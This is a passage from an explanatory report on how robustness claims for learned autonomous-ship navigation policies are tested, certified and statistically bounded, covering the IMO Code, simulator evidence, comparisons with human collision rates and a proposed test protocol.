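A ship can remain within its envelope even when one of its systems leaves its design domain. Suppose a ship has approval to navigate a strait with radar and cameras. If the cameras fail but the radar alone is good enough, the ship is in a degraded state and can continue. If the radar then fails too, the ship has left its envelope and should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. Until it reaches that state, the Code classifies the ship as unsafe.

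Designers should assess the risks of each fallback state and show that it prevents the situation from getting worse. The fallback response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, and testers should be able to try it beforehand.

Stopping may be a good fallback in mid-ocean, but in a fairway a large ship may run out of room before it stops, and a current could then carry it onto the bank. Handing control to a person is often better, but it also takes time. If a remote operator needs two minutes to understand the situation, a ship moving at 5 m/s travels 600 m before the operator acts. A fallback that works at sea therefore needs separate testing for each confined stretch of the route.

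The Code requires human oversight throughout. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) adds that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when ashore.

#### From simulation to certificate

The approval process has five steps: preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing and simulation, final approval, and operation. Some of these may run at the same time. Before testing begins, the flag state should approve a plan for checking the ship and its systems.

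Before full-scale sea trials, a flag state may issue a provisional certificate if developers have tested the individual systems and the state has accepted any simulation results that the plan calls for. The certificate covers only a stated period and test area. The Code also calls for extra safeguards during these trials, such as operating the ship in a different mode from the one in the final design.

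This gives simulators a useful but limited role. The Code defines validation as proof that a ship and its systems are safe and dependable "during real world operations", including abnormal and adverse conditions. A simulator campaign like the one at MARIN would not meet that definition on its own.

The chapters on certificates and approval set no minimum accuracy for a simulator. The developer proposes the evidence, and the flag state decides whether it is enough. The flag state can therefore ask for a simulator that includes bank forces only when a ship will use a canal. Two flag states could also accept very different simulators for similar ships.

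A major software change may require another survey, and the operator should reconsider the ship's concept of operations, the document on which its approval is based. Retraining a learned policy should probably count as a major change, even if the new policy does better on average.

IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary Code before making it binding. The U.S. Coast Guard expects IMO's safety committee to finalize a framework for this in December 2026, and development of the mandatory version is due in 2028. IMO expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

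### What DNV asks of a simulator

DNV's published research describes test systems in more detail than those chapters of the Code, but it consists of proposals, not class rules. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* (Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues, 2020) proposes connecting the navigation software to a digital twin, a simulated copy of the ship that includes its sensors and actuators, in a virtual world. A test manager generates scenarios to find poor performance and cover enough of the possible situations. It then scores the ship's safety and compliance with the COLREGs, and possibly its efficiency.

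*Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same notation for this scoring that Müller and colleagues used for the duty to give way. Precise formulas make results easier to repeat and compare, but they do not make the simulated ship more realistic.

DNV's file format for such tests, *maritime-schema*, stores a planned route for the own ship, fixed paths for the target ships and the avoidance system's solution. The ship's simulated motion is optional and stored separately. A test without simulated motion can check whether a proposed route is clear of other ships, but not whether a loaded tanker could follow it.

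The 2023 DNV paper also states that real trials are necessary to confirm simulated results. For confined waters, the most useful trials would compare the ship's measured turning and stopping with the simulator's predictions for the same water depth. Agreement in a deep test area would not show that the simulator is accurate in shallow water, where ships turn and stop differently.

### An unmanned bridge for the open ocean

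A developer can avoid many of these problems by leaving confined waters out of the operational envelope. In June 2026, The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reported on a new study of this approach by the South Korean technology company Avikus, its parent HD Hyundai, Polaris Shipping and ABS. They want to design a bridge that can be left unmanned in low-risk conditions on ocean passages with little traffic. The ship in the study is a 325,000-deadweight-tonne ore carrier, which spends much of its time on such passages.

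Polaris will use operating data from the ship to set the boundary between manned and unmanned operation, allowing for the time the crew needs to respond. ABS will assess the hazards and compare the concept with the IMO code. The partners had only just started, so the study provides no evidence yet that the bridge can be left unmanned safely. The article does not specify whether the navigation system contains a learned policy.

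The crew's response time matters because the ship must call them well before it reaches waters they need to handle. At 15 knots, a ship covers five nautical miles in 20 minutes. If an officer needs that long to wake up, reach the bridge and understand the traffic, the handover has to begin at least five nautical miles before the boundary. That boundary has to depend on traffic as well as distance from land, because a fishing fleet can make a patch of open ocean as crowded as a strait.

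Avikus expects an unmanned bridge of this kind to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the Code. If so, commercial approval could come years before anyone shows that software can handle a port. The approved ships would also gain many hours of experience in light traffic, but that experience would be a poor basis for extending their operating envelope to anchorages.

### Orca AI's extra pair of eyes

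By contrast, Lloyd's Register's 2026 trial of Orca AI included confined waters but left the crew in charge. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* describes an 828-nautical-mile voyage by a small container ship from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta, via Bar in Montenegro. The route included the Strait of Messina, congested water near ports and the anchorage at Marsaxlokk.

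Orca AI's SeaPod uses ordinary and thermal cameras to identify objects at sea and estimate their distance. It gives no steering or speed commands, so it is not a learned policy in the sense used here. The cameras could help with a gap in most of the simulations described earlier by detecting small craft that do not transmit AIS and may not show up on radar.

An assessor from Lloyd's Register sailed with the ship and compared the system with established navigation references. The trial measured precision, the share of reported objects that were real, and recall, the share of real objects that the system reported. If 100 vessels were in view and the system reported 95 objects, 90 of them real vessels, its precision would be about 95% and its recall 90%. The ten missed vessels would matter most if they were all small boats close to the bow. The published account gives no figures for either measure.

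During the trial, the crew also gave feedback on how useful the system was on the bridge. This feedback is a good test of a lookout aid because even a correct warning can do harm if it distracts an officer. To avoid a ferry that the system had detected in the Strait of Messina, the officers still had to judge what the ferry would do and whether there was room to turn.

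## What a robustness claim must show, and the harm of claiming too much

A robustness claim is a claim that a policy will keep performing well under conditions different from those it was trained in. For ships, the new conditions are usually real waters, and the evidence is usually a success rate from a simulator. That rate can mislead if the tester ran too few episodes to limit the effect of luck, or if the simulator differs from real waters. Statistics can bound the error due to luck, but running more episodes in the same simulator doesn't correct for its differences from real waters.

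### Too few runs

Sim2Sea's 90% success rate in Mini Port presumably means 27 successes in 30 voyages, since Cui and colleagues describe three training runs with ten test voyages each.

The exact binomial interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. If a policy succeeds in k of n independent episodes, the lower end L and the upper end U of the 95% interval satisfy

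P(k or more successes, if the true rate is L) = 0.025

P(k or fewer successes, if the true rate is U) = 0.025

If a policy's true success rate is p, the probability of exactly i successes in n independent episodes is C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. For 27 successes in 30 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for p based on this formula runs from about 73% to 98%, so the policy could fail in as few as one in 50 episodes or in more than one in four.

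Thirty voyages are also too few to rank similar methods. The policy with the COLREGs in its reward succeeded in 23 of the same 30 voyages (77%). If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 30% of such comparisons.

The interval assumes that voyages are independent, but ten voyages by one trained policy are not fully so, because they share its weaknesses. A standard correction divides the number of voyages by 1 + (m − 1)·c, where m is the number of voyages per policy and c is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten voyages per policy and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 30 voyages carry about as much information as 16 independent ones.

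Sampling error is much smaller in the Singapore study. With the safety filter, about 1.1% of the 7,600 test passages in the AEW anchorages ended in a collision, which gives an interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.4%. It is again doubtful that the passages were independent, since about 83 took place each day among many of the same anchored ships.

#### The rule of three

A policy that never fails in testing still has a failure rate that the test cannot rule out. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

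(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This rule of three is where the earlier 3/n bound and the figure of 30,000 episodes come from. Each failure raises the number of episodes needed:

| Failures in the test | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Episodes needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 78,000 |

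The policy must stay the same throughout testing. If developers retrain it after a failure, the count of test episodes starts again, because the earlier episodes tested a different policy.

A ship that enters or leaves port twice a week would need almost 300 years to complete 30,000 passages. Pham and colleagues report that their imitation policy runs at about 22,400 steps per second on a consumer graphics card. An AEW passage averages 87 steps, so simulating 30,000 passages would take about two minutes. The test data, rather than computing time, limit how strong a claim can be. They contain only 7,600 different AEW passages, and replaying those four times would not make 30,000 independent ones.

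### Encounters outside the simulator

Suppose that a share q of the encounters a ship meets in a real port are of kinds the simulator does not represent. They might involve a fishing boat without AIS, an agreement made by radio, or a bank that pulls the stern sideways. Let a be the policy's failure rate in the encounters that the simulator does represent, and b its failure rate in the others. The real failure rate is then

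p = (1 − q)·a + q·b

Simulation limits only a. After n failure-free runs, a is below about 3/n, but b could be anything up to 1, so the most that the test can establish is

p ≤ (1 − q)·(3/n) + q

If a system completes 3,000 simulated runs without failure but the simulator omits 5% of real encounters, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about 5.1%. Ten times as many failure-free runs would lower the limit to 5.01%, and no number of runs could bring it below 5%.

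A real rate of 5% would require the policy to fail in every unmodelled encounter, which is unlikely because most fishing boats will miss the ship whatever the policy does. The formula gives an upper limit, and a developer who believes the true rate is far lower needs evidence about b.

Even a small amount of such evidence would lower the ceiling considerably. If the policy passed 300 independent tests of the missing encounters without a failure, in a better simulator or at sea, b would be below about 1% and the ceiling would fall from 5.1% to 0.15%. Confidence in the combined figure is somewhat lower than in either limit alone, at least 90%, because both limits have to hold at once.

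The share q is an estimate. If an experienced pilot classified 200 real encounters and found that the simulator lacked something important in ten of them, the exact interval for q would run from 2.4% to 9.0%. A careful tester would use the upper end, 9%, in the formula.

The derivation also generously assumes that the simulator is accurate for every encounter it represents. An error in the modelled ship motion, like the one that made the ship leave its track under the Western Scheldt policy, affects every encounter, so the policy may fail more often in the modelled encounters as well.

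### How often human crews collide

A failure rate needs something to be compared with. Researchers who estimate collision risk for waterways start by counting collision candidates, pairs of ships that would collide if neither crew took any avoiding action. Friis-Hansen (2007), in *Basic Modelling Principles for Prediction of Collision and Grounding Frequencies*, then multiplies that number by a causation probability, the chance that the crews do not react in time:

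collisions = candidates × causation probability

*Probabilistic Collision and Grounding Analysis*, from IALA, an international organisation for buoys, lighthouses and other aids to navigation, gives typical values for well-regulated traffic in Japan of 0.5 collisions per 10,000 candidates for head-on encounters and 1.3 for crossings and bends. At a bend, the model assumes that one ship in 100 fails to turn, and only those ships can become candidates. MacDuff's 1974 study of the Dover Strait found 5 collisions per 10,000 candidates for head-on encounters and 1 for crossings.

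IALA's *Causation Probability Modelling* combines observations from different encounter angles into an overall causation probability of 0.84 per 10,000. A separate model of how officers detect and respond to each other gave 0.90 per 10,000. Crews therefore resolve all but about one in 10,000 of the encounters that would otherwise end in a collision.

#### Per encounter, passage and port call

A rate per candidate is not comparable with a simulator's rate per episode until someone works out how many candidates an episode contains. Friis-Hansen's formula for head-on traffic shows how. For one ship passing through a channel,

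candidates per passage = L × Q × (V₁ + V₂) / (V₁ × V₂) × G

where L is the length of the channel, Q the number of oncoming ships per second, V₁ and V₂ the two speeds, and G the chance that two meeting ships are on overlapping tracks.

Take a 10 km channel with 50 ships a day in each direction, all 30 m wide and moving at 5 m/s. A ship meets about 2.3 others on the way through. Suppose that the two streams of traffic are 200 m apart on average, and that individual tracks within each stream vary with a standard deviation of 50 m. G is then about 0.75%, so a ship meets one candidate in roughly 57 passages. If a port call consists of one passage in and one out, the head-on collision rates are:

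| Unit | Human crews, at 0.5 per 10,000 candidates | A policy that fails in 1% of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Meeting with another ship | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 13,000 |
| Passage | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 5,700 |
| Port call | 1 in 570,000 | 1 in 2,900 |

A developer could quote any figure in the last column. "One collision in 13,000 meetings" sounds much better than "fails in 1% of dangerous encounters", but the policy is 200 times worse than the crews in every row. A policy that collided in 1% of ordinary passages would be far worse, colliding about once in every 50 port calls. A developer who makes a claim therefore has to state its unit and explain how the test produced its encounters.

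Showing that the policy is as safe as the crews in this channel would take about 3.4 million ordinary passages without a failure, or 60,000 test episodes if each started from a candidate encounter. The smaller number assumes that the policy creates no new dangers. In the Singapore lanes, plain PPO took routes that recorded ships did not use, and a test made up only of the usual conflicts could miss any that such routes create.

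#### Limits of the human figures

IALA warns that the causation probabilities from the 1974 work depend on a crude traffic model that spreads ships at random across the waterway. A more realistic model would produce a different number of collision candidates and so need a different probability. The probabilities also vary by location, and researchers usually adjust them to match recorded accidents.

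A policy tested in clear daylight should be compared with crews in clear daylight, because visibility has a large effect on collision risk. IALA's *Causation Probabilities from Literature* relays a suggestion to double causation probabilities where visibility is below 1 km for 3% to 10% of the time, and to multiply them by eight where it is below 1 km for 10% to 30% of the time. *Ship Collision Frequency Estimation in Port Fairways* (2015) found collisions significantly more frequent at night than by day in the fairways it examined.

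A causation probability also reflects the actions of two crews, either of which can prevent the collision, whereas in a test against replayed traffic the policy must prevent it alone. If two equally careful crews failed independently, a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters would mean that each failed in 1 in 100. If they always failed together, for example because of fog, each would fail in 1 in 10,000. The rate for a single crew probably lies between these figures, but that range is too wide for a close comparison with replay tests.

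The Singapore records allow a more direct comparison. Crews completed all 21,341 test passages in the four anchorage groups without hull contact, so by the rule of three their contact rate is below about 0.014%. The imitation policy with its safety filter collided in about 2.2% of the same passages, at least 150 times as often. The usual objection to replayed traffic applies, and data cleaning might have removed a passage that ended in a collision, but neither seems large enough to explain a 150-fold difference.

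### A test protocol

A convincing claim about confined waters would need at least the following eight things.

1. **A named envelope.** Before testing, developers state the ship's size and loading, the waters, the least depth under the keel, the strongest current, the worst visibility and the densest traffic. The claim covers nothing outside those limits.
2. **A held-out port.** Developers freeze the policy and the settings of any safety filter before they load the new port's chart and traffic. One port is a start, but ports differ, so the number of ports matters as well as the number of episodes. If a policy met its standard in all of ten randomly chosen ports, up to 26% of similar ports could still be places where it would not.
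3. **Reactive and rule-breaking traffic.** The same frozen policy meets replayed ships, ships that follow the COLREGs and ships that neglect them, with separate results for each. In the learned-policy studies that Müller and colleagues reviewed, the traffic either did not react or consisted of other learned policies. An adversary that searches for failures needs retraining for every new version of the system, as the experiments of Sitorus and colleagues showed.
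4. **Sensor faults.** Testers add position errors that change at every step and errors that persist, along with late reports, missing vessels and a noise estimate that is wrong. They raise each fault until the policy fails, and publish the level at which it does.
5. **Shallow-water motion.** The simulator includes squat, bank forces and slower turning, and its predictions agree with measured turns and stops at the same depth under the keel.
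6. **A classical planner as baseline.** A planner without a learned part runs through the same episodes with the same hull and sensors. Without it, nobody can tell whether a 90% success rate reflects a good policy or easy scenarios. The planner of Patil and colleagues is a reasonable candidate because it allows for sensor error and shoals, though they have shown results only from simulation.
7. **Versions chosen off the test set.** Training produces many versions of a policy, and picking the one with the best test score turns luck into apparent skill. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 80%. If a tester runs each through 30 independent episodes, the best will score about 91% on average. Filter settings and alarm thresholds need separate data for the same reason.
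8. **Published failures.** Developers release every failed episode in a form that others can replay, together with the number of runs and, at sea, the number of times an operator took over.

The protocol takes a lot of work, and a first study of a new algorithm need not meet all of it. A study that skips most of it can still be good research if it limits its claims accordingly. Pham and colleagues, for instance, state that their benchmark "does not validate policies for operational vessel control".

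#### What each case tested

In the table below, a case gets credit for running a test, whatever the result.

| Case | Items met | Items partly met | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trondheim policies (Meyer and colleagues) | Held-out coast | Published failures, described without rates | Target ships never reacted |
| Three-port policy (Lin and colleagues) | None | Reactive traffic, all compliant or running the same policy | Trained in every port used for testing |
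| Singapore policies (Pham and colleagues) | Sensor faults; versions chosen off the test set, in a repeat analysis | Reactive traffic, as copies of the policy; published failures, as a breakdown with examples | Same waters in training and testing; no hull forces |
| ASVSim ferry (Lesy and colleagues) | None | Held-out port, as generated channels | No shallow-water forces |
| Western Scheldt policy (Eloot and colleagues) | Shallow-water motion | None | Track following only, with no other ships |
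| Sim2Sea (Cui and colleagues) | Classical baseline; versions chosen off the test set | Sensor faults, as small errors in training and real sensors at sea | Familiar maps; no count of runs at sea |
| Training on counterexamples (Müller and colleagues) | None | Reactive traffic, all compliant | Two ships and no land |
| Adversarial search (Sitorus and colleagues), system not learned | None | Rule-breaking traffic; published failures, as examples | No target ship tried to avoid a collision |
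| VOYAGER AI at MARIN (MarineLink), possibly not learned | None confirmed publicly | None confirmed publicly | No published scores |

In no case is the full range of conditions covered by the robustness claim specified. None of the learned policies that had to avoid other ships was exposed to squat, bank forces, or traffic designed to break the rules.

Results from different rows cannot be combined into a broader robustness claim. The Trondheim policies were tested on a new coast and the Western Scheldt policy was tested with shallow-water forces, but no policy was tested with both. The combination could be harder than either test alone, because a ship that turns slowly in shallow water has more trouble finding its way among unfamiliar islands.

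### When a claim goes too far

An overstated claim can lead to approval for waters where nobody has tested the system. Flag states judge the developer's evidence themselves under the IMO code. An official who relies on an abstract or a headline could easily miss the limits of the Sim2Sea trial or the MARIN campaign, and shipowners and insurers may read even less.

#### Supervisors who stop watching

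Developers often respond to doubts about a policy by keeping a person in charge of it. This works only if the person stays ready to intervene, and an exaggerated claim about the policy's robustness gives them a reason not to.

Officers on the bridge are slow to discover from experience that a claim was exaggerated. An officer who supervises two passages a day would wait nearly 14 years, on average, to see a failure that happens once in 10,000 passages. If the true rate were ten times higher, the average wait would still be well over a year. For most of that time, the officer could not tell which rate was correct and would have to rely on the published figure when deciding how closely to watch the system.

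The 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty off Nantucket is a well-documented case of over-reliance on automation. The cable to its satellite antenna came loose soon after it left Bermuda, and the receiver switched to estimating the position from course and speed. The autopilot followed that estimate for more than 30 hours while wind and current carried the ship about 17 miles off its route. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the causes as including the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, poor training, deficiencies in the system's design and missed warning signs. The system had no learned part, but its errors built up unnoticed because it kept steering smoothly, and the same might happen with a learned policy.

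MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) describes a similar concern in the 2025 annual report of the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch. The investigators observed that people make poor monitors, find other things to do when they have too little work, and can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them of danger. MarineLink presents this as a reason to rethink watchkeeping around digital aids, and some of its sources are companies that develop them. The finding is a problem for any automated system that depends on a person to catch its mistakes.

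#### Two accidents with drone boats

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents during US Navy tests of autonomous boats. In July, off California, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, in a separate test, an autonomous vessel under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water but survived and declined medical attention.

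The only source for the causes of both accidents is an unnamed person with direct knowledge, who attributed them to a combination of software failures and human error. These included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and the two boat builders declined to comment. Reuters does not say whether the software contained a learned policy.

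The accidents show a kind of failure that the simulations described earlier leave out, although they are not evidence about learned collision avoidance. Those simulations deliver every command from the policy to the ship, perhaps with a small delay or error. On a real ship, commands pass through software from several suppliers, and people start, stop and tow the ship while that software is running. Failures that arise this way belong in the unmodelled share q.

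Reuters also notes that in April the Navy unit responsible for the boats had publicly celebrated a successful demonstration of the control software as a major step forward. There is no evidence that this announcement contributed to the accidents. But one successful demonstration rules out only failure rates above 95%, by the exact formula behind the rule of three.

#### Research aimed at the wrong number

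Inflated results also affect what researchers work on next. If a field measures progress by success on familiar maps, researchers are rewarded for raising that number. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of modelled encounters and 5% of real encounters are unmodelled. Its real failure rate could be as high as 5.95%, if it fails in every unmodelled encounter. Cutting failures in the modelled encounters tenfold would lower that maximum only to 5.1%, while evidence that the policy fails in at most 10% of the unmodelled ones would lower it to 1.45%. A survey of how fishing boats behave in one harbour might therefore do more for safety than a new algorithm, though the algorithm is usually easier to publish.

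### The cost of waiting

Demanding too much evidence also does harm, because ships with human crews keep colliding while engineers test. MarineLink cites the UK investigators' finding that the number of significant collisions between merchant ships shows no sign of falling. One of its examples is the Solong, which ran into the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate. A system that reliably prevented even some of these accidents would save lives, and a regulator who delayed it for years would share responsibility for the deaths it would have prevented.

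The argument often rests on the share of accidents caused by human error. IALA reproduces a risk calculation for collisions with fixed objects in which human failure accounts for 75% of the causation probability, and agrees that human failure dominates in practice. But the calculation attributes 60% of the total to an officer falling asleep, which IALA considers implausible in confined waters, where it expects crews to be alert.

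Even an accurate percentage of accidents caused by human error would not show how many accidents a policy could prevent. Accident statistics leave out the thousands of encounters that people resolved safely. A policy that replaced the crew would have to resolve those too, and it would introduce new failures. If it eliminated accidents caused by fatigue but mishandled one in 100 of the encounters that would end in collision without evasive action, it would cause far more collisions than it prevented.

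A small chance of serious failure can outweigh a probable benefit. Suppose a policy would probably halve the human rate of 1 collision in 10,000 candidates, but might instead cause collisions in 5% of them. If the chance of that failure were above about 1 in 1,000, deploying the policy everywhere would be expected to cause more collisions than it prevented. Simulation alone is unlikely to give enough confidence that the chance is lower than that.

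Delay is harder to justify if the deployment is small and easy to stop. A failure rate of 5% would become apparent within a few dozen dangerous encounters, and a crew ready to take over could prevent most of the harm. The case against delay is therefore strongest for systems that assist a crew. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports that real-world test data suggest AI watchkeeping aids can reduce the risk of collision in challenging navigation. IALA notes that passenger ferries collide less often than ordinary merchant ships, and attributes this to their having two navigators on the bridge who know the area. A good lookout aid might provide part of the benefit of a second navigator without steering the ship.

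Developers can also gather evidence about how a policy would steer before letting it control a ship. The policy runs on the bridge and records the commands it would give while the crew navigates as usual. Pilots then review the moments when the policy and the crew disagreed. Such a trial would reveal kinds of encounter missing from the simulator and help to estimate how common they are, at little risk. It cannot replace a closed-loop test, because the ship never carries out the policy's commands, so the policy never has to recover from its own mistakes.
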